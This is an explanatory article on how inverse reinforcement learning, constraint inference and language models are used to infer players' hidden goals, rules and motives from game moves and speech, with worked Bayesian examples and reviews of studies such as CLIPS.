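# Can language models infer the hidden plans and constraints behind human play in games?

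## What it means to infer a player's hidden plan or constraint

Inferring a player's hidden plan means working out the purpose or rule behind the moves from what the player does and says. For example, White in a chess game can force checkmate by moving the queen next to Black's king. Black's rook has to capture the queen, which blocks the king's last escape square, and White's knight then gives mate. White thinks for a minute and moves the queen back to safety. This looks like a blunder until the observer learns that White has bet a friend never to give up the queen in this game. Given the bet, the retreat is sensible, and perhaps the best move available.

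White's bet is a constraint, a rule or limit that removes options a player would otherwise take. A hidden plan is a sequence of moves or a goal that a player intends but hasn't disclosed. Knowing either is useful. An opponent who knows about the bet can stop worrying about queen sacrifices, and a chess teacher who knows about it won't spend the next lesson on a mating pattern that White had already seen.

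Researchers now test large language models on this kind of problem. These programs learn to predict what comes next in huge quantities of text, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions. Newer "reasoning" models also write out long intermediate working before they answer. A model usually receives the game as text, including the rules, the moves so far and sometimes what the players said to each other. In most of the experiments, it has no built-in procedure for inferring players' plans or constraints. Any skill it has comes largely from what people have written about games and about one another, so researchers have to test it to find out what it can do.

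### What can be hidden

The bet is only one possible explanation of White's retreat. White may have a different goal, such as reaching an ending that White wants to practise. Or White may be cautious and dislike sacrifices in any game, in which case the cause is a motive, a lasting preference that shapes a player's choices. Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, count both moral and non-moral concerns as motives, including greed (pursuing one's own gain whatever happens to others) and risk aversion (avoiding uncertain outcomes when the possible loss is large).

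Unlike chess, many games have private information. A poker player who raises may hold a good card, and a player who talks vaguely in a party game may be hiding a role. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests whether models can infer such facts from a history of actions in a simplified form of poker and in The Chameleon, where one player does not know the secret word the others share. The hidden information in these games is a fact about the deal, which an observer can check by turning the card over.

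A chess player who passes up a checkmate may not have seen it. Such a limit on how far a player thinks ahead is easy to mistake for a different goal. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze. When there is only a blue star, the agent walks to it. When an orange star is also within easy reach, it chooses the orange one. But when the route to the orange star is harder to find, though not longer, it chooses the blue one. An agent with fixed preferences that always planned perfectly would not make all three choices, but one that preferred orange and could look only a few steps ahead would. Jacob and colleagues then estimated such limits from the moves of people playing chess against each other, and the estimates correlated with the players' skill.

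Any of these causes can produce the same move, but they lead to different play later. The bet affects only one game. A cautious player will also be cautious in the next game, and perhaps at cards. A player who missed the mate will stop missing it after a few lessons. An observer who infers the wrong kind of cause may therefore explain the current move perfectly and still predict later moves incorrectly.

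### Two research traditions

One tradition, in computer science, treats the problem as one about rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that maximise its reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and estimates the rewards the agent is pursuing. Inverse planning, a closely related method, estimates which goal would have led a roughly rational planner to the observed actions. Constraint inference usually takes the reward as known and estimates which options the agent is ruling out. For White, that means assuming a wish to win and looking for a rule under which the retreat makes sense. All these methods need a precise account of how goals lead to moves, which the formulas provide.

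Psychologists approached this kind of inference through theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from it. Typically developing children form this ability between the ages of three and seven, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" seriously and use it to mean a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, which a person can use both to predict an action from a belief and to explain an action by a belief. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, instead treat theory of mind as a description of behaviour and see little practical difference if a system predicts well without an explicit model of the other mind.

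That disagreement affects how we interpret the experiments. Many language models already do rather well if they only have to predict accurately, but requiring them to also get the reason right is a much stricter standard.

### Playing, predicting, naming and applying

Four abilities are easy to confuse: playing well, predicting the other player's next move, naming the reason for a move, and applying that reason in a new situation. A strong chess program would beat White without inferring that there was a bet, so winning shows only that the program plays well.

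A model can also predict an opponent's moves without using the prediction to choose its own. Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a programmed opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, forecast 96.8% of the opponent's moves correctly, but it could forecast Rock and then fail to play Paper. With a win worth one point and a loss worth minus one, its moves earned about 0.97 points per round less than the best reply. Random play would have earned 1.00 less. Riemer and colleagues call the forecasting "literal" theory of mind and the adapting "functional". Llama-2 is long out of date, so its score doesn't show how current models perform, but forecasting and adapting are still separate measurements.

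A model's winnings can also improve while its estimate of the opponent's behavior stays poor. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses a repeated game of hide-and-seek with only two options. Suppose the opponent has a 55% chance of choosing the first option. A seeker who estimates 95% is badly wrong but still looks in the more likely place, because every estimate above 50% leads to the same choice.

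A model can predict a player's moves without knowing the reason for them. Suppose Ann and Ben both play Rock in every round of rock-paper-scissors. A model that predicts Rock for Ben is right every time, but Ben may always play Rock, or he may copy Ann's previous move. The record so far fits both rules, so a model scored only on its predictions isn't penalized for inferring the wrong one. If Ann then switches to Paper, Ben will switch in the next round only if he is copying her.

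Real models can also get the statistics of play nearly right while misidentifying the strategy behind it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, showed three models a 200-round match between two programmed players, one who favoured paper and one who mixed paper and scissors. After some 40 to 60 rounds, the best of the three, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, forecast the balance of wins, draws and losses with almost no error on one measure. Yet it named both players' strategies correctly in only 41.5% of the rounds. Dozens of the misses must have come after the forecasts had settled, so the slow start cannot explain them all. In a larger study, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, asked models to identify players and then continue the game in their style. Of 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 41.8% had move frequencies so close to the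 right ones that shifting at most 2% of the moves would have made them match.

A model can also identify a player's rule and still fail to apply it. Wang and colleagues gave models the true history of a game and asked only for the next step. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had identified the player correctly, it got the next step right 66.7% of the time in its ordinary chat mode and 97.2% in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 got it right 89.5% of the time. The chat mode's error rate of one in three is high for such simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move. The reasoning mode removed most of these errors, at least for a single step.

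Predicting what a player will do in a new situation is the hardest of these tests and probably the most telling, since a memorised pattern helps least there. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, found that the best models came close to human accuracy in predicting players' choices in one economic game. However, the models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and they could not transfer their understanding of a player to a different game. People can do this by inferring the player's motive. Someone who has worked out that a player is greedy can predict how that player will act in a game that is new to both of them.

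### Watching a game and playing in it

An observer in a fixed-history test gets a recorded game and predicts from it, so the answers cannot change what follows. This makes for a clean comparison, because every model sees the same evidence. It also spares researchers from relying on the win rate, which, as Wang and Liu point out, squeezes pattern recognition, planning, luck and opponent modelling into one number. (Opponent modelling is the forming of an estimate of how another player chooses, in order to predict or respond to that player.)

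Unlike an observer, a participant changes what the other player sees with each move, and an opponent who is also making predictions may adapt. But a participant can also run experiments. Ann can switch to Paper just to see what Ben does, while an observer has to wait until she happens to. A good participant has to notice what is still unknown, choose a move or question that would reveal it, and use the answer, and recorded games test none of these skills.

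Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a conversation game around this difference in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts to reveal or withhold depends on what the target already knows and values. When o3 could read this information on the screen, it did very well against a programmed target that responded only to relevant facts. When o3 had to ask for the information or infer it, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions.

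When people replaced the programmed target, o3 did better than the human persuaders, but its advantage was statistically significant only in the versions where the target's knowledge and values were visible. Unlike the program, people can be persuaded by fluent rhetoric that has nothing to do with what they individually know or want. So success at persuading people is, on its own, weak evidence that a model has inferred what they know or want.

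### Human players and programmed players

To score an inference, researchers compare it with the ground truth, which is the player's independently known plan, constraint, motive or role. They know this exactly for a programmed player because they wrote its rule. They can also check whether the moves contained enough information to identify the rule. Wang and colleagues did this with a simple statistical procedure that picks, from a list of candidate rules, the one that makes the observed moves most probable. It identified every player correctly at every game length. The language models saw the same moves and the same list, so their mistakes were failures to use the evidence. Researchers can't check this as cleanly for a person whose possible reasons don't come as a list.

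A programmed player is a limited substitute for a person because it doesn't get bored, change its mind halfway or follow two motives at once. Xie and colleagues describe their programmed opponents' internal states as exact targets but "not validated human mental states".

Observers' expectations about people can also mislead them. Vigil-Escalera and colleagues had 127 people aged 10 to 20 predict the choices of four programmed players in a series of economic games. Every player cooperated in exactly half the games, so a general impression of how nice a player was did not help. Participants predicted the greedy and the risk-averse player with 74.5% accuracy. For two players who followed the reverse of those rules, as no ordinary person would, accuracy was 42.4%, which is below chance, because participants expected them to behave like ordinary people. A language model trained on human writing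 may well make the same mistake. If so, a test with odd artificial rules would understate how well the model infers people's motives, and a test with familiar motives could overstate it, since the model could score well just by assuming typical human behavior.

With human players, researchers have to establish the ground truth in other ways. They can deal a player a card or a role, which fixes the player's private information. They can also assign a goal or a rule and trust the player to follow it, or ask the player about their plans and constraints. If the player has a motive the researchers didn't assign, they can often only ask about it or watch the same person play many more games.

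### What moves show and what explanations add

A move shows what a player chose from the alternatives available in one position. It is informative to the extent that rival explanations would have led to different moves. White's bet doesn't affect play in a game where sacrificing the queen is never a good idea, so an observer could watch fifty such games without detecting it. Constraints are hard to infer because they change a player's moves only when the player would otherwise have chosen the forbidden option.

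A player's explanation can reveal what the moves don't show, such as an option White considered and rejected, or a plan that Black's next move made impossible. Some researchers record what players say during play, called a think-aloud report, alongside the moves. Words can also quickly establish what would take many rounds of play to infer. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot works on a construction with a person whose target view is hidden from it. For each possible target view, a language model generates plausible actions and compares them with what the person has done. The system then updates its estimate after each message and each time the person places or removes a piece.

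But people speak with their own intentions and incentives, as Wu, Liu and colleagues stress in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, and a listener has to allow for that, as with a sales pitch. In a game, the incentive to mislead can be strong. Even an honest player may not know exactly why a move felt right. If White says after the game, "I just didn't see it", that may be true, or White may be hiding the bet. White's move the next time a queen sacrifice wins on the spot will be better evidence than the remark.

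## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers rewards and constraints

Each time White passes up a winning queen sacrifice, the bet becomes a better explanation of White's play. Inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference formalize this reasoning. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought it into reinforcement learning in 2000. They note that the main difficulty is that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, if an agent gets zero reward whatever it does, any behaviour is optimal.

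### The noisy-choice model

To infer rewards from moves, the observer needs a rule that connects the two. "People always make the best move" won't do, because a single blunder would then refute every sensible guess about what the player wants. The usual choice is a noisy version, which Jacob and colleagues credit to Duncan Luce's work of 1959:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer gets probabilities by calculating exp(β × value) for every available action and dividing each result by the total. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the player picks the better options. When β is zero, the player chooses at random, and as β grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best option.

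Suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, worth 10, 8 and 5, and β is 0.5. The three exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 12.2, which sum to 215.2, so the player chooses A about 69% of the time, B 25% and C 6%. These percentages would stay the same if we added 100 to all three values, or if we doubled the values and halved β. An observer therefore can't infer the absolute size of the rewards from the moves alone. This ambiguity is harmless because the player's ranking of the moves doesn't change.

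Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(reward | moves) ∝ P(reward) × P(moves | reward)

The first term on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the observer found a candidate reward before seeing any moves. The second is the probability of the observed moves if that candidate were correct, which the observer gets by multiplying the noisy-choice probabilities of the individual moves. The observer does this for every candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. In a game like chess, the value of a move depends on everything that may follow it, so each candidate reward requires its own round of planning, and this planning takes most of the computing time. Inverse planning uses the same rule with goals in place of rewards, and some versions also count what the person says as evidence.

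### Inferring what a player forbids

In constraint inference, the observer already knows that moves A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 5. Suppose the observer assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the player having a rule against playing A. Under that rule, the noisy-choice model gives B a probability of 82% and C a probability of 18%.

The player now chooses B. A player with the rule does that 82% of the time and a player without it 25% of the time, so the move is about 3.2 times as likely under the rule. The observer started with odds of 1 to 9 in favour of the rule, a probability of 0.1. The odds are now 3.2 to 9, a probability of about 0.26. A second B raises the probability to 0.54, and a third raises it to 0.79.

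Removing A makes each remaining move 3.2 times as likely, so any move other than A, whether B or C, is equally strong evidence of a rule against A. If the player chose A even once, the probability of that rule would fall to zero, because a strict rule has no exceptions.

The observer learns more when the rule forbids a move the player would otherwise be likely to choose. If the rule forbids C, the worst move, each turn without C multiplies the odds of the rule by only 1.06, and about twenty such turns provide as much evidence as a single refusal of A. The player's reliability matters too. With β at 2, a player without any rule would choose A 98% of the time, so a single B would raise the probability of a rule against A from 0.1 to 0.86, more than three Bs from a careless player would.

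An observer usually suspects more than one rule. Scobee and Sastry showed how to search through many candidates, assuming that all are equally plausible beforehand. The best constraint is then the one that rules out the largest share of what an unconstrained person would probably have done, without ruling out anything the person did do. Without a limit, this criterion would forbid everything the observer has not yet seen. Their algorithm therefore adds one simple ban at a time, on a place, an action or some feature of the situation, and stops when the next ban would hardly improve the fit.

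Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated agents crossing a grid of 81 squares from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The algorithm recovered most of the constraints from 100 journeys but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely have reason to make that move, so its absence gave almost no evidence of a ban.

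The algorithm was also tested on sixteen volunteers, who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. It received their paths as moves between squares one foot wide, and had already learned the reward from earlier walks through the empty space. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, though it missed some blocked squares and marked three that were clear. The algorithm therefore inferred a constraint from human behaviour, and the result could be checked against the real obstacle. But an obstacle is much easier to recover than a private rule, because everyone avoids it every time. The method requires that no recorded path break the constraint, so if a chess player forgot the bet in one game out of fifty, the method could not recover it.

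### The alternating procedure

Listing every possible ban is impractical in a large game, and impossible when positions vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that gives each combination of situation and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). In their example, a traveller can reach a goal over either of two bridges. The lower bridge is shorter, but a lion is sitting on it. The program has the information that quick arrivals earn more reward, but none about the lion.

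1. With no constraints yet, the program learns the most rewarding behaviour, which is to take the lower bridge.
2. The program compares this with the person's behaviour. The person always takes the upper bridge, so the network lowers its score for the lower bridge and raises it for the upper one.
3. The program learns the most rewarding behaviour again, this time under the new constraint, and returns to step 2. It stops when its own behaviour matches the person's.

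In the example with A, B and C, the first round produces a program that mostly plays A. The player never plays A, so the method marks it as forbidden, and in the second round the program plays B 82% of the time and C 18%. If the player has made ten moves and all of them were B, the absence of C could easily be luck, because a player with no rule against C would produce such a run about 13% of the time. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for marking too much as forbidden, which pushes the network towards the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

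The result may still not be the rule that the person had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who avoids hitting trees. A good driver must also avoid getting too close to a tree at too high a speed to miss it. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the procedure recovers the larger set of situations in which a collision has either happened or become inevitable. Similarly, a chess player determined not to lose the queen would also avoid every position where the opponent could trap it. "Never lose the queen" and "never enter a position where the queen is doomed" lead to identical moves. Such rules lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. For example, a car with better brakes can safely drive closer to the trees, so a constraint learned from the old car would be too strict for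 it.

### A constraint or a preference

The calculation with A, B and C gave the player only two options: have a rule against A, or choose normally. But the player may simply like B better. Perhaps she values B at 10 and A at 8, whatever the official payoffs are. The three explanations predict the following choices:

| Explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, official payoffs | 69% | 25% | 6% |
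| Rule against A | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| No rule, prefers B to A | 25% | 69% | 6% |

Each B now favours the rule over the preference by a factor of only 1.19, so it would take eighteen in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the observer gives the rule and the preference a prior of 0.1 each, then after three Bs the rule has a probability of 0.54, the preference 0.33 and the ordinary player 0.13. Any such probability is only as reliable as the observer's list of explanations. When the observer hadn't thought of the preference, the rule had a probability of 0.79 after the same three moves.

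The rule and the preference are harder to tell apart when the player is more reliable. With β at 2, one choice of B was nearly enough to distinguish a rule-follower from an ordinary player, but separating the rule from the preference with the same confidence as before would take about 190 such choices. A perfectly reliable player would choose B every time under either explanation, so an observer could never learn which is true. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence could single out one explanation, however well the observer analyses it. A language model that fails to find the player's rule in such a record has therefore not made a mistake.

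Raising the payoff of A to 20 would help show whether the player has a rule against A or only values it two points less. If she values it two points less, A would be worth 18 to her and she would play it 98% of the time. If she has a rule, she would still play B 82% of the time. Seeing her play B once more at the new payoff would raise the probability of the rule from 0.54 to 0.99, and seeing her play A once would show that she has no such rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with two paths. A person always takes a detour that earns 9 over a short path that earns 10. Either the short path is off limits or the person feels a penalty of, say, 1.5 for using it. If the detour's payoff falls to 8, a person with the penalty will switch to the short path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while a person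 with the rule will keep taking the detour.

White's bet may be a penalty too. If the stake was a cup of coffee and someone offers White a thousand dollars to win, White will probably give up the queen. People would break many of their own rules for a large enough reward, but an observer who has seen only ordinary stakes can't know how large it must be.

A remark can help reveal a rule, as a change in payoffs can. Suppose that 30% of players with the rule would say at some point "I'm not allowed to play A", and that only 1% of other players would. Hearing it after three Bs raises the probability that the player has the rule from 0.54 to 0.97. If the other players would say it just as often, to mislead an opponent, the probability stays at 0.54. The inference therefore depends on the two percentages, which no record of moves contains. Estimating them requires knowing how people talk, which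 is one reason to expect language models to be useful here.

Inference is harder when the observer knows neither the rewards nor the constraints. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, infer both together, but they must specify in advance what kind of reward the task could have. In one test, a simulated robot carries an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. They allow the task reward to depend only on where the tray is and where it should go, use it to explain as much of the behaviour as it can, and treat the rest as the constraint. In new situations, their method's success rates were up to 72% higher than those of the next best method. That is a good result for a robot with a single task, but it would be much harder to list in advance everything a chess player might care about.

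### Goals and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the player tries to get what she wants, with occasional slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

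It can't be done from behaviour alone, even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that connects them. Three of the pairs are almost comically simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and the planner is perfectly rational.
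- The person wants to do anything but that, and the planner is perfectly irrational, always picking the worst option.

The noisy-choice model has a small version of this problem. A player with β = 0.5 who values the moves at 10, 8 and 5 behaves exactly like a player with β = −0.5 who values them at −10, −8 and −5, because β × value is the same for both. The second player wants to lose but most often chooses the move it values least. Researchers exclude that player by requiring β to be zero or more, which is a reasonable assumption, but the moves provide no evidence for it.

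Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and planner, and find that the principle doesn't help. The three silly pairs are among the simplest available. The pair in which the person has the opposite goals and the opposite planner is about as simple as the true one, since two minus signs turn one into the other. They also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include all the particular ways in which people go wrong. The principle fails even without this conjecture, because simplicity can't separate the true pair from its opposite.

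Their poker example shows how this might look in a game. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and be judging from the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win a large pot and be judging from his confidence, which suggests he has the better hand. In practice, an observer would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she is roughly competent at getting what she wants.

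Observing more play, in any number of games, doesn't solve this problem. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Telling a rule against A from a preference for B is different, because the observer can do that by seeing how play responds to a change in payoffs.

### Russell's objection and Armstrong's reply

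Russell, who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, doubted that the result mattered much in practice. His example was a game that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong recounts the objection in a blog post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, and agrees about Kasparov. But he has played chess against his own young daughter, tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed. An observer who assumed that every chess player wants to win would have misread those games. The two cases differ in context, such as the prize money and the opponent's age, and an observer can't learn from the moves what that context means. Language models have been trained on a great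 deal of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, so Armstrong suggests they could supply the missing assumptions.

He tried this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one prompt, Kasparov is playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. In the other, Kasparov makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he wants to encourage. GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

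Both answers are sensible, but GPT-3 may not have used the moves to reach them. Both prompts describe the same move, queen to d3, as a mistake, and differ only in the opponent and the stakes. GPT-3 could have answered from what it had read about champions and fathers, and might well have given the same answers if the prompts had left out the move. In Bayesian terms, the model supplied a plausible prior, but Armstrong's prompts didn't test whether it could update that prior based on the play. A test of that would keep the daughter as the opponent and vary the moves. For example, Kasparov might ignore three pieces she had left undefended in one game and checkmate her in fifteen moves in another.

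A good prior also isn't enough when the player is unusual. White's bet could mislead a model the way reversed motives misled the young people in the study by Vigil-Escalera and colleagues. Models can fail at the other half of the calculation too, as they did when Wang and colleagues gave them a list of strategies to choose from.

It is unclear whose assumptions a model supplies. One reader of Armstrong's post got the same answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful answers. The sensible judgements about Kasparov may therefore have depended on that further training, and on the people whose feedback OpenAI used. Armstrong and Mindermann had cited evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

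Another reader proposed instead that a language model predict what someone with a given goal would do, and that Bayes' rule then be used to infer the goal from those predictions. The model might be better at this than at inferring goals directly, because writers describe behaviour much more often than they state the person's true goal alongside it, and when they do state a goal they are often wrong. The proposal is also easier to test, because researchers can compare predicted moves with real ones.

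Armstrong's reply answers the theorem. The theorem rules out getting the assumptions from observing behaviour, but a model trained on human writing gets them from that writing. However, a handful of prompts about obvious cases is very weak evidence that language models can infer goals from play.

### How far a player looked ahead

The noisy-choice model poorly explains why players miss good moves, because it makes the chance of an error depend only on how much worse the chosen move is. But people miss a checkmate in six moves far more often than a checkmate in one, although both win the game.

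Jacob and colleagues replace the random noise with a limit on thinking, which they call an inference budget. They run a search algorithm on the position and record which move it would choose after one step of search, after two, and so on. If a player's moves tend to match the choices that the algorithm makes early on, the player probably has a small budget. The budget can vary from move to move, so the method estimates how probable each budget is and averages over them:

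P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | budget)

A long search passes through all the shorter ones, so trying every budget takes no more computation than trying the largest. According to MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, the idea came from earlier studies showing that chess players spend less time on simple moves and that stronger players plan for longer in difficult games.

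In a first test on simulated agents in a maze, the method had to infer both the rewards and the budgets. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, against 20% for the noisy-choice model, and recovered their budgets almost perfectly. However, the simulated agents did choose by limited search, as the method assumes.

The chess test used games between people on the website Lichess. Jacob and colleagues first trained a neural network on about six million moves to suggest likely moves and judge positions. They then took 50,000 moves by players in three bands of Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, and estimated the budgets of each group. The bands ran from 800–1000 (beginner level) to 2000–2200. The budget is the number of positions the search examines, so it measures how much a player looks ahead more than exactly how many moves ahead they look.

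Budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and in games with more time on the clock. This pattern is expected, but the method found it using labels for the group each move came from, with no information about which groups should think harder.

The gain in prediction was very small. With players grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.17% of 12,040 new moves. An older method, which estimates how closely players stick to the moves that first occur to them, predicted 43.77%, or about 48 fewer moves. With the same budget for every player, the new method predicted 43.64%, and the network without any search predicted 42.06%. The pattern in the budgets is better evidence that the method measures something real. However, nobody knows how far these players actually looked ahead, and the estimates describe groups, not individuals.

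The same approach worked on a conversation game in which one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out from three. A model in which the speaker simply names the colour fitted the pairs who often failed. Speakers in more successful pairs sometimes seemed to think about how the listener would interpret their words.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues assume that everyone wants to win, so their method would attribute White's queen retreat to shallow search. Constraint inference assumes that White can see the checkmate, so it would attribute the retreat to a rule. The retreat alone is consistent with both explanations, but other positions can distinguish them. A player who can't see far will miss long combinations of every kind, whereas White will find the long ones that keep the queen and decline even the shortest that gives it up.

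### Language models and constraints that people follow

A limited search of the research literature found no direct test of whether language models can infer constraints that human players follow.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing whether language models can infer a player's hidden constraints. The models saw a few examples of legal play in chess, Texas hold'em, a dice game or blackjack, and had to work out the rules, including special ones that the researchers had invented and kept secret. These rules apply to every player, so a model doesn't have to consider that a particular player might be cautious, might have missed something or might have made a bet.

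Other experiments hide a strategy from the model. In one task from *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), a model plays several practice games against an opponent with a fixed secret strategy, then a final game. Only the final game is scored, so a model could do well without being able to say what the strategy was. Wang and colleagues did ask models to name the strategy, but their players were also programs.

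Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, connect constraint inference with language more directly. To make language agents safer, they built a system that learns safety rules from examples of good and bad behaviour, which they tried in a text-only navigation task. The bad examples make the problem easier than it is for someone watching a game, who never sees examples labelled as what a player would not do.

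A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some chess players a secret rule, pay others a small bonus for keeping the queen, and give a third group no rule but very little time. The games would need to include positions where keeping the queen puts the player at a disadvantage. A program that applied Bayes' rule to the same moves would show how much a perfect observer could infer, and researchers could compare the language models' answers with that.

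## Inferring a goal from moves and a spoken request

Researchers have already made that kind of comparison for goals, which are easier to assign and check than private rules. In the most thorough study, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a player moves through a puzzle and asks a helper for something, and an observer has to infer the player's goal. The researchers wrote a program to do this, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). They scored it against the player's true goal and compared it with 100 people and with a language model working alone.

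### Doors, Keys and Gems

The game takes place on a grid with walls, coloured doors, coloured keys and four gems. The player wants one particular gem and has a robot assistant, which can pick up keys, hand them over and unlock doors but can't collect gems. Each key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. A gem's colour is only a label, so the yellow gem may be behind a red door. The player and the robot both see the whole board, and the only thing the robot doesn't know is which gem the player wants.

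Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems in which the player typically makes a few moves and then a single request, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" A second request would have revealed the goal. Many of the requests are awkward in ways the researchers had seen in exploratory studies of how people communicate. For example, the player may say "this door" when two doors are equally close, or ask for one red key when the route needs two. In some problems, the goal stays uncertain even after the request.

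The player in this test is a scripted program, and the people in the study were observers recruited online in the United States. Each observer watched animations of 15 problems. For each problem, they read the request, ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal, and then chose the keys or doors the robot should deal with. This gave 50 judgments per problem.

### How CLIPS gets from evidence to a goal

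CLIPS starts with the list of candidate goals. There are four gems, and each gets a probability of 0.25.

Next, CLIPS scores the moves. For each gem, an ordinary search program plans how the two players could fetch it together and estimates how much effort each available move would take. The noisy-choice model turns those estimates into probabilities, so a step along the route of least effort to the yellow gem is likely if yellow is the goal, and unlikely if the goal lies the other way. CLIPS tries 33 values of β, from 1/8 to 32, and averages over them. It also considers several sets of effort values, because some players would rather leave the fetching to the robot.

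Only the player's own moves count as evidence. The robot has been standing still, and a program that treated this as part of the joint plan could conclude that the player wants a gem they can get without help.

Then comes the request. For each gem, CLIPS looks ahead along the plan and picks out the actions a player might mention, which are picking up keys, handing them over and unlocking doors. It combines up to three of them into possible commands, such as "hand me a key that is red". Here the language model comes in. It receives 18 examples of commands with matching English sentences, and gives the probability that someone with a particular command in mind would have used the player's actual words. CLIPS adds this up over all the commands that fit the plan:

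P(request | plan) = Σ P(command | plan) × P(request | command)

Finally, it multiplies everything together:

P(gem | moves, request) ∝ P(gem) × P(moves | gem) × P(request | gem)

In one puzzle, the player asks for "the red key" when the board has three red keys. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. They are based on the assumptions that the routes to the yellow and red gems both need a red key, and that the player's first steps are consistent with heading for either the yellow or the blue gem.

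| Gem | P(moves) | P(request) | Moves only | Request only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.4 | 0.20 | 40% | 45% | 73% |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.20 | 10% | 45% | 18% |
| Blue | 0.4 | 0.02 | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Neither the moves nor the request alone raises the probability that the yellow gem is the goal above 45%, but together they raise it to 73%. In the real puzzle, CLIPS also inferred that the yellow gem was the goal. The best plan for getting that gem uses Key 2, so the robot should fetch that key. The word "red" fits all three keys equally well, so a robot that took the request literally might have brought either of the others.

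The language model only scores how well a sentence expresses a command. It doesn't receive the board or name a goal. This limited role is probably why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could use curie, a small OpenAI GPT-3 model that was already old at the time. They preferred it to models further trained on human feedback, which tend to give overconfident probabilities.

### What the request adds

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran CLIPS with the moves alone and with the request alone. The table shows the average probability each observer assigned to the true gem and the correlation between its goal judgments and the human raters' average judgments.

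| Observer | Probability of the true gem | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS, request only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, moves only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
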